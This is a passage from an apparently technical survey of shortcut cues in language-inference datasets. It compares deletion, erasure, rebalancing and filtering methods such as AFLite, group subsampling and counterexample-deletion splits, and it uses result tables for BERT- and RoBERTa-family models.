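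$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y_i\mid x_i)-\hat\mu_i\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose training lasts four epochs. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 has a confidence of 0.95 and a variability of 0.03, and is *easy to learn*. One with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 has a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.06, and is *hard to learn*. One with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a variability of 0.30 and is *ambiguous*. In SNLI and three other datasets, most examples were easy to learn for RoBERTa-large.

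The method needs a full training run but no guess about the cue. The scores are fairly stable, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs on WinoGrande, a pronoun task. Researchers who look for cues often take easy-to-learn examples as cue-aligned and hard-to-learn ones as counterexamples, which Reif and Schwartz do in one version of their method. (In another, they cluster the examples and treat those with a minority label in their cluster as counterexamples.)

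Confidence is a doubtful guide to which examples have easy cues. It was high on SNLI examples where human annotators agreed with one another, so many easy examples may simply be clear. Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many of the hard examples had wrong labels. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained RoBERTa-large, and found that the flipped examples moved to low confidence. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original data, where it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples.

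Two of the researchers relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. The samples are small, but the difference is large. Deleting the hard-to-learn examples to remove counterexamples also removes many mislabeled or ambiguous examples, and the two changes may affect accuracy in opposite directions.

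### Deleting, erasing and rebalancing

After sorting the examples, researchers can handle the cue in three ways. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailed pairs and 261 others with full word overlap in MNLI, and these counts illustrate how the results of the three approaches differ.

Deleting the cue-aligned examples removes the 2,158 entailed pairs. The cue then appears only in the 261 pairs that are not entailed, so it rules out entailment, like the Excluder symbol in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Deleting all 2,419 pairs would instead remove the cue from training, but it would also remove those 261 pairs, which are the only evidence that the cue can mislead.

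*Erasure* keeps the examples but removes the cue, in this case by rewording each hypothesis so that the premise no longer contains all its words. Rewording by hand is slow, and the new wording may change the label. Some methods instead erase the cue from the model's internal representation. LEACE, for example, removes the directions that correspond to the cues. In *UNMASK*, this lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, evidently because it also removed information needed for the task.

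*Rebalancing* keeps the cue in the data but makes it uninformative. If the 261 other pairs were split evenly between neutral and contradiction, keeping about 130 of the entailed pairs would give each label a third of the overlap pairs. This removes about 2,028 examples, almost as many as deletion does, but it leaves overlap pairs with every label in the training data.

*UNMASK* divides examples into groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of the cue (six in MNLI), and samples equally from each. One way to use these groups, called DFR, is to retrain only the model's final layer on them. On CivilComments, where mentions of religion or race are a cue for toxicity, DFR raised BERT's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups from 59.0% to 71.8%. On MNLI, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without improving robustness. *UNMASK* attributes this failure to keeping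 the rest of the network fixed, because retraining the last layer can't change how BERT handles syntax.

### Does the main model use the same words?

All three operations assume that the main model would otherwise rely on the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on examples that a partial-input model got right. They edited the rest of the input, such as the premise, so that the correct label changed while the part with the cue stayed the same. Models trained on full inputs often predicted the new label, which they couldn't have done from the cue alone. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and data.

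Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared BERT with a hypothesis-only model as part of a larger experiment. The experiment also covered FEVER, a task in which the model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. For each dataset, they used two bias-only models, TinyBERT and a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or the claim.

If f_y(x) is the score that model f gives the correct label y before it converts scores into probabilities, the effect of leaving out word j is

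$$e_f(j) = f_y(x) - f_y(x \text{ without word } j).$$

The effects of all the words in an example form a vector, one for the bias-only model (b) and one for the main model (m). The similarity of the two models on that example is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(e_b,e_m) = \frac{\sum_j e_b(j)\,e_m(j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j e_b(j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_m(j)^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that both models depend on the same words in the same proportions. Suppose the words in the hypothesis "He never worked" have effects of (0.1, 3.0, 0.2) for the bias-only model and (0.2, 1.0, 2.0) for the main model. The cosine is then about 0.51, because both models use *never* but the main model depends more on *worked* than on *never*.

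Two annotators compared the two models' vectors for 1,000 examples and judged whether the models had used similar evidence. There were 250 examples for each combination of dataset and bias-only model, spread evenly over the range of cosines. The annotators agreed on roughly nine out of ten of the examples they both judged. In 92.5% to 97.4% of randomly chosen pairs, the example judged similar had a higher cosine than the one judged different. Amirkhani and Pilehvar used these judgments to set a cosine threshold for each combination, below which the evidence counted as different, and applied it to all examples that both models got right.

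On MNLI, the share of examples that BERT handled differently was almost the same with TinyBERT (32.4%) as with the hypothesis-only model (32.0%). On FEVER, it was about a third with the claim-only model but close to half with TinyBERT. BERT and the bias-only models differed most often when the evidence supported the claim. They differed least often when the evidence refuted the claim, and in those cases BERT relied heavily on the same cues as the bias-only models. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest discounting examples less if they have the label "supports".

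The annotators' agreement shows that the cosine summarizes the vectors well, but they judged only the vectors, so the human check doesn't test whether leaving out words reveals what a model relies on. For example, if two words carry the same information, omitting either may have little effect. The percentages could also be too low for the partial-input models, because the comparison then covers only the words of the hypothesis or claim. A main model that weighs those words the same way but also uses the premise would count as similar.

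Amirkhani and Pilehvar's result undermines the assumption that a bias-only model can predict the main model's reasoning. But it doesn't establish that a third of the discounted examples were teaching BERT the intended feature because, as they warn, the main model may handle an example differently from the bias-only model and still be biased.

### Testing a cue by editing it out

*UNMASK* tests individual cues on individual models. GPT-4o first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of Python. For MNLI, this produced 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. A statistical test then identifies patterns associated with a label in one part of a 5,000-example sample, and the test is repeated on the rest of the sample. The ten best remaining patterns are then used in two tests of the trained model.

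*UNMASK* first screens the rules on counterexamples. If a rule links a cue to contradiction, its counterexamples are the examples that have the cue but a different label. The test checks whether the model predicts contradiction more often on these than on examples without the cue. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. This shows only a correlation, because examples with the cue may also differ in other ways.

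In the second test, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the cue but should preserve the label. The Python rule confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. *UNMASK* counts a cue as used if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The table shows six of the ten rules.

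| Rule | Points to | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Mean drop for BERT (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 39 | 88.5 | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 54 | 38.7 | 13.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 60 | 9.1 | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 53 | 31.6 | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
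| *There*, *is*, *are* or *was* in premise, *no* or *none* in hypothesis | Contradiction | 72 | 4.2 | 6.8 | BERT |
| *Always*, *all* or *every* in premise, *never*, *none* or *no* in hypothesis | Contradiction | 83 | 1.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, so deleting examples based on BERT's cues may remove some that did not harm RoBERTa. The last rule in the table has the strongest association with its label, but *UNMASK* concludes that neither model uses it. That conclusion is weak for BERT. Its average drop was about as large as for negation, but the test had only 27 edited pairs and would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

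A positive result also needs caution, because GPT-4o removes all the cues in an example together, so the drop is an upper bound on the effect of any one of them. An edit that removes word overlap also has to introduce new words, which could make an entailment harder to recognise for reasons other than the lost overlap. The edits usually preserve the label. In a human check of 50 edited language-inference pairs, 45 kept their label, and the other five changed because of small shifts in meaning, such as *never* becoming *rarely*.

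*UNMASK* also shows what can happen if researchers skip the second test. In IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labeled as positive or negative, the statistical stage chose ten rules based on words such as *stupid*, *terrible* and *excellent*. Eight occurred often enough for the editing test, and BERT failed to show reliance on any of them, with an average change of 0.67 points. Debiasing against these eight rules anyway changed accuracy as follows, for the three methods with published figures on all four datasets:

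| Test data | Accuracy with ordinary training (%) | Change with DFR (points) | Change with SCER (points) | Change with LEACE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (ID) | 92.07 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −19.85 |
| SST-2 (OOD) | 87.84 | +1.15 | −0.23 | −3.67 |
| Yelp (OOD) | 91.41 | −0.75 | +0.36 | −11.47 |
| TweetEval (OOD) | 78.95 | −3.67 | +1.15 | −16.20 |

SCER penalises the model for encoding the cue. Of the eight methods tried, all except LEACE stayed within half a point of ordinary training on IMDB. On the other datasets, accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell, with a few gains of about a point or less. All these figures come from one training run of one model, so differences of a point could be due to chance.

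The failure likely occurs because these words express the opinion the model is meant to identify. An edit that replaces *terrible* but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words. BERT recognises those words too, so its prediction hardly changes. The statistical test could not have detected this problem, because a word that expresses the intended feature predicts the label just as a shortcut cue does.

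## What happens when easy examples are deleted?

He et al. had good results from deleting exactly the planted cues, and they also tried deletion on the unmodified SNLI and MNLI datasets. They trained a bias-only model, removed every training example it got right, and trained the main model normally on the rest. Some of the resulting models did worse than guessing. Milder kinds of deletion have worked much better. The evidence on both comes from models from 2021 or earlier.

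### The deletion baseline on SNLI, MNLI and HANS

He et al. used three bias-only models. The first, BERT with only the hypothesis as input, reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI. The second, a bag-of-words model, adds up the word vectors of each sentence and so ignores word order. It reached 81.2% on SNLI and 66.1% on MNLI. The third reached 76.7% and 65.4% using handcrafted features, such as which words the two sentences share, whether the hypothesis contains "not", and how much the sentences differ in length. If the models did about as well on the training data, deletion removed between half and four fifths of the examples.

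The main models were BERT and two older networks, the decomposable attention model (DA) and ESIM. DA matches words across the two sentences, ignoring their order, while ESIM processes the words in order. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary SNLI and MNLI test data.

| Training | SNLI: BERT | SNLI: DA | SNLI: ESIM | MNLI: BERT | MNLI: DA | MNLI: ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all examples | 90.8 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
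| Deletion by hypothesis-only model | 71.2 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| Deletion by bag of words | 35.8 | 27.1 | 22.2 | 54.9 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Deletion by handcrafted features | 46.3 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 51.7 | 34.6 | 37.4 |

BERT scored 81.7% to 84.3% on MNLI when trained using product of experts with the same three bias-only models, so the information about the cues was not the problem.

He and colleagues report a separate F1 score for each label on HANS. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers with that label that are right) and recall (the share of pairs with that label that the model labels correctly). Half of the HANS pairs are labeled entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. The handcrafted bias-only model got exactly these scores. The table gives BERT's results, with entailment before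 the slash and non-entailment after it.

| Training on MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis-only | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| Product of experts, handcrafted features | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| Deletion by hypothesis-only model | 67.2 / 46.0 | 65.2 / 36.6 | 75.5 / 72.2 |
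| Deletion by bag of words | 5.4 / 66.4 | 8.5 / 64.2 | 34.8 / 65.3 |
| Deletion by handcrafted features | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 |

On lexical overlap, deletion by handcrafted features raised the F1 score for non-entailment from 7.8 to 66.0 but lowered the score for entailment from 67.2 to 10.0. Because the two kinds of pair are equally common, the share of each that BERT got right can be calculated from the F1 scores. It was about 99% of the entailed pairs and 4% of the others after ordinary training, and about 5% and 96% after deletion. Overall accuracy was about 51% both times, so BERT had gone from nearly always answering "entailment" to almost never doing so. Product of experts with the same features was a real improvement, with about 87% of the entailed pairs and 62% of the others right.

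### How deletion reverses a cue

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that deleting every contradiction example containing "no" would turn the word into evidence against contradiction, just as deleting the entailed overlap pairs in MNLI would turn overlap into evidence against entailment.

Suppose a task has two labels and 1,000 training examples, and a cue predicts the correct label in 900 of them. Deleting those 900 leaves 100 examples in which the cue is always wrong. This makes the cue more informative, because a model that followed the cue would have been right on 90% of the original examples, while a model that chooses the opposite label is right on all of the remaining ones. If researchers instead keep 100 of the 900 examples along with the 100 counterexamples, the cue is right half the time and doesn't help predict the label.

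Deletion can even create a cue where there was none, because a bias-only model has to give an answer on every example. Suppose it answers "neutral" on 300 examples that contain no usable cue, and 100 of them happen to be neutral. Removing these correct guesses leaves 200 examples, none of them neutral. The main model's input includes everything the bias-only model used, so it can learn to predict that model's answer and avoid it. Exact deletion in the cheating-feature experiment did not have this problem, because the random label words left in the data still matched the true label about a third of the time.

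Reversed cues are an inferred explanation for the poor results on SNLI and MNLI. He and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on familiar data to the smaller training set. But a model that had learned nothing could score 34.2% on SNLI by always giving the most frequent label. After deletion by bag of words, DA scored 27.1% and ESIM 22.2%. To score that far below the baseline, the models must have learned something about the label and applied it in reverse.

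The size of the drop also fits. A model that always avoids the bias-only model's answer can be right only where the bias-only model is wrong. That limits its accuracy to 18.8% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI, and ESIM scored within four points of this. For handcrafted features on MNLI the limit is 34.6%, exactly what DA scored, though a match to the decimal is surely a coincidence. BERT always scored well above these limits, so it must have agreed with the bias-only model on some examples, presumably because it had learned something about the sentences' meaning.

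Neither a shortage of training data nor mislabeled examples can explain scores this low. If the bag-of-words model was as accurate on the training data as on the test data, deleting the examples it got right would have left about 103,000 SNLI pairs (fewer if it was more accurate). In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, BERT reached 87.6% after training on a random 92,000. Mislabeled examples are more common among those that remain, since a bias-only model tends to get them wrong. But even if the deletion had spared all of the roughly 15,000 SNLI examples that Swayamdipta and colleagues' classifier flagged as mislabeled, they would make up about 15% of what was left. That might lower accuracy somewhat but wouldn't push a model below chance.

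Gururangan and colleagues also objected that easy examples contain knowledge the model needs. The word *animal* is a cue for entailment in SNLI, but a model still has to learn that a dog is an animal. They suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead of eliminating them.

Deletion beat product of experts in one set of results, the constituent pairs. With deletion by the hypothesis-only model, BERT scored 72.2 for non-entailment, against 40.8 with product of experts, and slightly higher for entailment. Its accuracy was about 74%, against about 63%. ESIM showed the same pattern. A hypothesis-only model can't see word overlap, so its deletions have no particular tendency to reverse that cue. They reverse cues in the hypothesis instead, which lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 65.5%.

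However, the model may have succeeded by learning to avoid the hypothesis-only model's answers. Judging by its F1 scores, the hypothesis-only model got only about 34% of the constituent pairs right, compared with about half of the other two kinds. Avoiding its answers would therefore improve a model's score on constituent pairs without improving its understanding of them.

### Deleting in rounds

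Le Bras and colleagues made the filtered SNLI subsets of *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* with an algorithm called AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering. It deletes a few examples at a time and then looks again at which of the others are easy:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the training data and discard those examples. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a vector.
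2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on the vectors in one part and have it predict the labels in the other.
3. Give each example i a predictability score, the share of correct answers among the predictions E(i) from classifiers that did not train on it:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{|\{\hat y \in E(i) : \hat y = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}$$

4. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, but only those that reach a threshold τ.
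5. Go back to step 2. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Ideally, AFLite would find the subset, above some minimum size, on which such classifiers do worst. But the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so AFLite uses this greedy approximation.

Retraining the classifiers in every round should protect against reversal. If we delete 100 of the 1,000 examples from before in each round, the classifiers at first learn to follow the cue, so the cue-aligned examples score highest and are deleted first. After eight rounds, 100 of each kind are left, the classifiers can only guess, and a threshold of, say, 0.75 stops the process. If a round removed too many cue-aligned examples, the next classifiers would learn the reversed cue and the counterexamples would become predictable, so they would be deleted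 next. Deleting 900 examples at once would amount to the blunt method, because the classifiers would not be retrained between deletions.

In a small experiment in the same study, Le Bras and colleagues arranged points in concentric circles and labeled each point by its circle. A linear classifier can't learn this pattern, but it succeeded when they added features that gave away the label for 75% of the points in each class. AFLite then removed most of the points with these features, and the linear classifier failed again. Enough of the circles remained for a non-linear classifier to solve the task.

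On SNLI, filtering with a strict threshold left 92,000 training pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% on development data that had gone through the same filter. Hypothesis-only RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the one third expected by chance, so some cues in the hypothesis remained. Le Bras and colleagues also tried deleting the most predictable examples in one pass with a single model, down to the same dataset size. RoBERTa then scored 72.1%, which they take as a sign that the simpler method leaves the dataset easier. Some of the extra 9.5 points could come from reversed cues. If the development data go through the same deletion as the training data, a cue reversed in one is also reversed in the other, so a model that learns the reversed cue scores higher.

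The tests on other data are therefore more telling, except for the HANS scores, which cover only non-entailed pairs. He and colleagues' blunt deletion also does very well on those pairs. The NLI stress tests are better evidence because they contain all three labels. The model trained on 182,000 filtered pairs scored 79.1%, 72.0% and 79.5% on their three parts, compared with 77.9%, 73.5% and 79.8% after training on all 550,000. He and colleagues' deletion baseline did about as badly on the stress tests as on HANS as a whole, so the stress tests should have revealed a similar failure here. On a set of diagnostic questions about logic, word meaning and similar topics, filtering changed the scores by less than three points in either direction.

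Training on the filtered data first also led to higher accuracy on ANLI. After further training on ANLI's own examples, the model scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8% on the three rounds, compared with 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% for a model first trained on all of SNLI.

AFLite has worked less well for making tests harder. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered only the test data of four language tasks, using each of 18 models in turn to produce the vectors. When the strongest model produced them, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, though most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. The scores were so close that a few examples could change the models' ranking, which also depended on which model was used for filtering. Scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained network as the one used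 for filtering. AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels.

Phang and colleagues also found that the weakest models did slightly better on MNLI when a stronger model did the filtering. They suggest that a weak filter removes the examples that simple rules get right and keeps those that contradict them, so weak models, which rely on such rules, score below chance. This looks like cue reversal in the test set. Their results don't refute AFLite as a filter for training data, but they make RoBERTa's fall from 92.6% to 62.6% hard to interpret, because RoBERTa was also the filter.

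### Balancing the groups

If researchers know the cue, they can rebalance the data directly without searching for easy examples. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) did this by *group subsampling*. They grouped each dataset by label and cue, then deleted random examples from the larger groups until every group was the same size as the smallest.

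Their MNLI training set has 206,175 pairs, and the cue is one of four negation words in the hypothesis. Of the 14,671 pairs with such a word, 11,158 are contradictions, 1,992 are neutral and 1,521 are entailed. Group subsampling keeps 1,521 pairs in each of the six groups, which removes the connection between negation and contradiction but also more than 95% of the data.

Idrissi and colleagues tested it on three more datasets. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the cue is the person's gender. In Waterbirds, it has to tell water birds from land birds, and the cue is the background. CivilComments is the collection of toxic and non-toxic comments. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table shows accuracy on the group each model does worst on, averaged over five runs. The comparison methods keep the whole dataset. Group reweighting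 draws examples from each group equally often, and group DRO puts the most weight on groups with the highest current loss.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 162,770 | 4,795 | 206,175 | 269,038 |
| Left after group subsampling | 5,548 | 224 | 9,126 | 50,924 |
| Ordinary training (%) | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Group subsampling (%) | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
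| Group reweighting (%) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO (%) | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

(The counts for CivilComments are for a version with one cue, whether a comment mentions any of eight identities.)

On the datasets other than MNLI, group subsampling roughly matches the more complicated method with 3% to 19% of the data. On MNLI it gains 1.3 points, which is probably noise. Idrissi and colleagues also tried balancing only the labels. This deleted just 309 pairs from MNLI, whose labels are almost balanced already, yet the worst-group score was 2.7 points below ordinary training.

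Group DRO, by contrast, gained more than ten points on MNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the cue is rare. Negation occurs in about 7% of the pairs, and a model has to learn many other things to do well, so discarding most of the data hurts it as much as removing the cue helps. This should worry anyone who works on language inference, where rare cues like this one are common. It also supports using methods that keep all the examples and change their weights.

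Reweighting, however, depends more heavily than deletion on regularisation and early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only light regularisation and no early stopping, the average worst-group score fell by 12 points for group reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for group subsampling. Under these conditions, a large network can fit every training example, so the weight of each one hardly matters. Subsampling is less affected because the network is not trained on the deleted examples.

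All of these methods also depended on a validation set with group labels. Choosing the best model by average accuracy instead lowered group subsampling's score by 10.4 points and ordinary training's by 15.6.

### Why less data can help the worst group

In learning theory, more data are usually better because each further example rules out some classifiers that would otherwise fit. But those results bound the error of the worst classifier that fits the data, whereas training produces one particular classifier. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studies which one it produces in the linear case. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, training with the usual logistic loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whose position depends only on the most extreme examples.

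The simplest version has one feature and two classes of the same shape, a majority with p examples centred on −μ and a minority with m examples centred on μ. The fairest boundary is at zero. The widest margin puts it halfway between the outermost examples of the two classes. Let U(n) be the value that a random draw, measured from the centre of its class, exceeds with probability 1/n. The outermost of n examples lies about that far from the centre, so the boundary ends up near

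$$\theta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(U(p)-U(m)\bigr).$$

For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, U(10,000) is 3.72 and U(100) is 2.33. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the boundary shifts by about 0.7 towards the minority, only because a bigger sample contains more extreme cases. If the centres are 3.72 from zero, this shift raises the minority's error rate from about 0.01% to 0.13%. Deleting 9,900 majority examples makes the two extremes about equal and moves the boundary back towards zero. If the feature has a uniform distribution, each class has fixed limits that more examples can't exceed, so deletion doesn't help.

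With a cue, the same imbalance tilts the boundary. The label, through the intended feature, now shifts the centre of each of the four groups by a distance ‖μ‖, and the cue shifts it by ‖ψ‖. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the extremes of the large groups reach further than those of the small groups by at least 2‖ψ‖ (plus small correction terms), ordinary training converges to the classifier it would find if the small groups didn't exist. That classifier weights the intended feature and the cue in the ratio ‖μ‖ to ‖ψ‖. Under this condition, group subsampling has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training with high probability. If the extremes hardly grow with more data, ordinary training learns to ignore the cue without subsampling.

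Chaudhuri and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds and CelebA. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on all the data and then, as in DFR, retrained only the last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when they reduced the network's output to its four main components, where the theory applies better. The distributions did have long tails.

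The theory probably explains the direction of these gains better than their size. Error rates in the two-class example stay far below 1%, while the gain on CelebA is 47 points. Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned the same type of network for its worst group, ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA, and group subsampling added about six points.

Balancing can hurt performance in ways the theory leaves out. *When More is Less* (2023) examines models trained on medical data from two hospitals, where the hospital can become a cue for the disease, as in the pneumonia example. Of 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had helped, deleting examples to equalise the disease rates made the results worse in 26. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of all tasks, but in only 16% when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same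 size, so the loss of data explains much of the harm. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that no amount of balancing is right in general, because too little leaves cues in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

Balancing the training set does not necessarily remove a cue from a model's internal representation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares a punctuation mark that is irrelevant to the label with word overlap, which can matter to whether one sentence follows from another. As balancing weakened the link between the punctuation and the label, the punctuation became harder to recover from the representation. Word overlap stayed at least as easy to recover as before.

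## What happens when counterexamples are deleted instead?

The opposite experiment keeps the cue-aligned training examples, deletes the counterexamples, and then tests the model on counterexamples. The cue gives the right answer throughout training and the wrong answer throughout the test, so a model can do well only by learning something else, which training doesn't require. The language experiments of this kind use BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, models from 2018 to 2021.

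Reif and Schwartz argue that this tests robustness better than training on filtered data does. Filtering leaves subtle cues behind, and a model trained on the filtered data may still depend on them. If the model scores well, researchers can't tell whether it can avoid relying on cues or was just trained on fewer of them. Reif and Schwartz want benchmarks to include a split like this alongside the usual training and test sets, though they don't suggest collecting biased data on purpose.

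Without counterexamples, the training data may not determine what the model should learn. If the cue is right in every training example, the labels fit the task of detecting the cue just as well as they fit the real task. Reif and Schwartz reply that the cue-aligned examples still contain the intended feature, so a better method might learn it too. They also say that deleting every counterexample isn't essential to their approach. Deleting them all made the test as hard as possible and meant they didn't have to decide how many counterexamples count as a few.

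### Splitting by clusters

Reif and Schwartz used the datasets MNLI, ANLI, Quora question pairs, and WANLI. WANLI is a language-inference dataset. A language model wrote examples resembling difficult ones from MNLI, and crowd workers then revised and labeled them.

They split each dataset in three ways, always with RoBERTa-base as the scorer. Two of the splits treat the examples with the lowest average confidence as counterexamples, using dataset cartography for one and a partial-input model for the other. The third looks for *minority examples*, whose label is unusual among similar examples:

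1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-base on the task and use it to turn each training example into a vector.
2. Group the vectors into 1,500 clusters. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model for one epoch to predict each example's cluster instead of its label.
3. Group the new model's vectors into 10 clusters.
4. Find the most common label in each cluster, and treat the examples with any other label as counterexamples.
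5. Assign each test example to the cluster of the nearest training example and apply the same rule.

Step 2 is necessary because a model fine-tuned on the task places examples with the same label close together. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, ordinary clustering produced clusters in which, on average, less than 5% of examples had a minority label. Step 2 raised that share to 15%. On ANLI and WANLI, the rule in step 4 would have marked more than 40% of the training data, so Reif and Schwartz counted only the rarest label in each cluster as a minority label.

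The examples in a cluster may be similar in meaning rather than share a cue, in which case the minority examples are just unusual or difficult. Reif and Schwartz also tuned this method to make the test harder, by choosing the clustering settings that most reduced accuracy on SST-2, which is not one of the four datasets in the main experiment.

The clustering determined how many examples to delete, and they deleted the same number for the other two splits. This left 79% of the training data for MNLI, 82% for Quora and ANLI, and 87% for WANLI. As a control, they trained on random subsets of the same sizes.

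### What the models lost

The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, averaged over three training runs.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | Quora | WANLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterexamples by cartography** | | | | |
| All training data | 59.9 | 59.4 | 19.7 | 14.8 |
| Random subset | 59.5 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 15.7 |
| Counterexamples deleted | 51.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| **Counterexamples by partial input** | | | | |
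| All training data | 79.7 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 34.9 |
| Random subset | 79.7 | 78.0 | 58.0 | 34.1 |
| Counterexamples deleted | 68.2 | 60.3 | 43.5 | 16.0 |
| **Counterexamples by clustering** | | | | |
| All training data | 71.9 | 73.5 | 60.2 | 44.3 |
| Random subset | 71.9 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 44.2 |
| Counterexamples deleted | 50.5 | 31.3 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| **Ordinary test data** | | | | |
| All training data | 90.4 | 92.0 | 76.2 | 55.4 |
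| Random subset | 90.3 | 91.6 | 76.0 | 55.1 |
| Counterexamples deleted (mean of the three splits) | 88.4 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 51.2 |

Deleting the counterexamples lowers scores by 8 points on average with cartography, 16 with partial input and 32 with clustering. For DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, the losses are 12, 15 and 31 points. Random deletion never lowers scores by more than about two points, so the smaller training set explains very little of these losses.

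The ordinary MNLI score drops by two points. Counterexamples make up about 21% of the MNLI test data in each split, so the losses on them alone would have lowered the ordinary score by 2.9 points on average. Accuracy on the other pairs must therefore have risen by about a point.

On Quora, the model trained without the clustering method's counterexamples got 31.3% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 27.9% on duplicates and from 69.9% to 33.0% on the other pairs, so the model did not just start preferring one answer. It seems to have learned the most common label for each kind of question pair and applied it even where it was wrong. But a model that always gave the most common label in each cluster would get every counterexample wrong. RoBERTa still got about half of them right on MNLI, so it had also learned something else, either from the remaining examples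 or in pretraining. This gives some support to Reif and Schwartz's reply to the objection.

The cartography results are harder to interpret. Even with all the training data, RoBERTa-large gets only 14.8% of ANLI's counterexamples right, far below the one third expected from guessing. These are the examples that RoBERTa-base kept getting wrong, and a larger version of the same model will probably miss many of them too. Some are probably mislabeled, like many hard-to-learn SNLI examples. Training without mislabeled examples could lower a model's score on these counterexamples even while making it better at the task.

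HANS avoids this problem because its templates fix the correct labels. RoBERTa-large got 56.5% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right when trained on all of MNLI, 55.7% when trained without a random set of examples, and 2.9% when trained without the counterexamples that the clustering method found. It got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right in all three cases. The clustering method had no information about word overlap, yet it removed nearly all the examples that had kept RoBERTa from relying on word overlap.

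Reif and Schwartz found a smaller drop on PAWS, a challenge set for duplicate detection in which many sentence pairs share most of their words but differ in meaning. After training on all the Quora data, the model correctly labelled 17.7% of the non-duplicates. The figure was 13.4% after random deletion and 4.9% after the counterexamples were deleted.

### Which counterexamples matter

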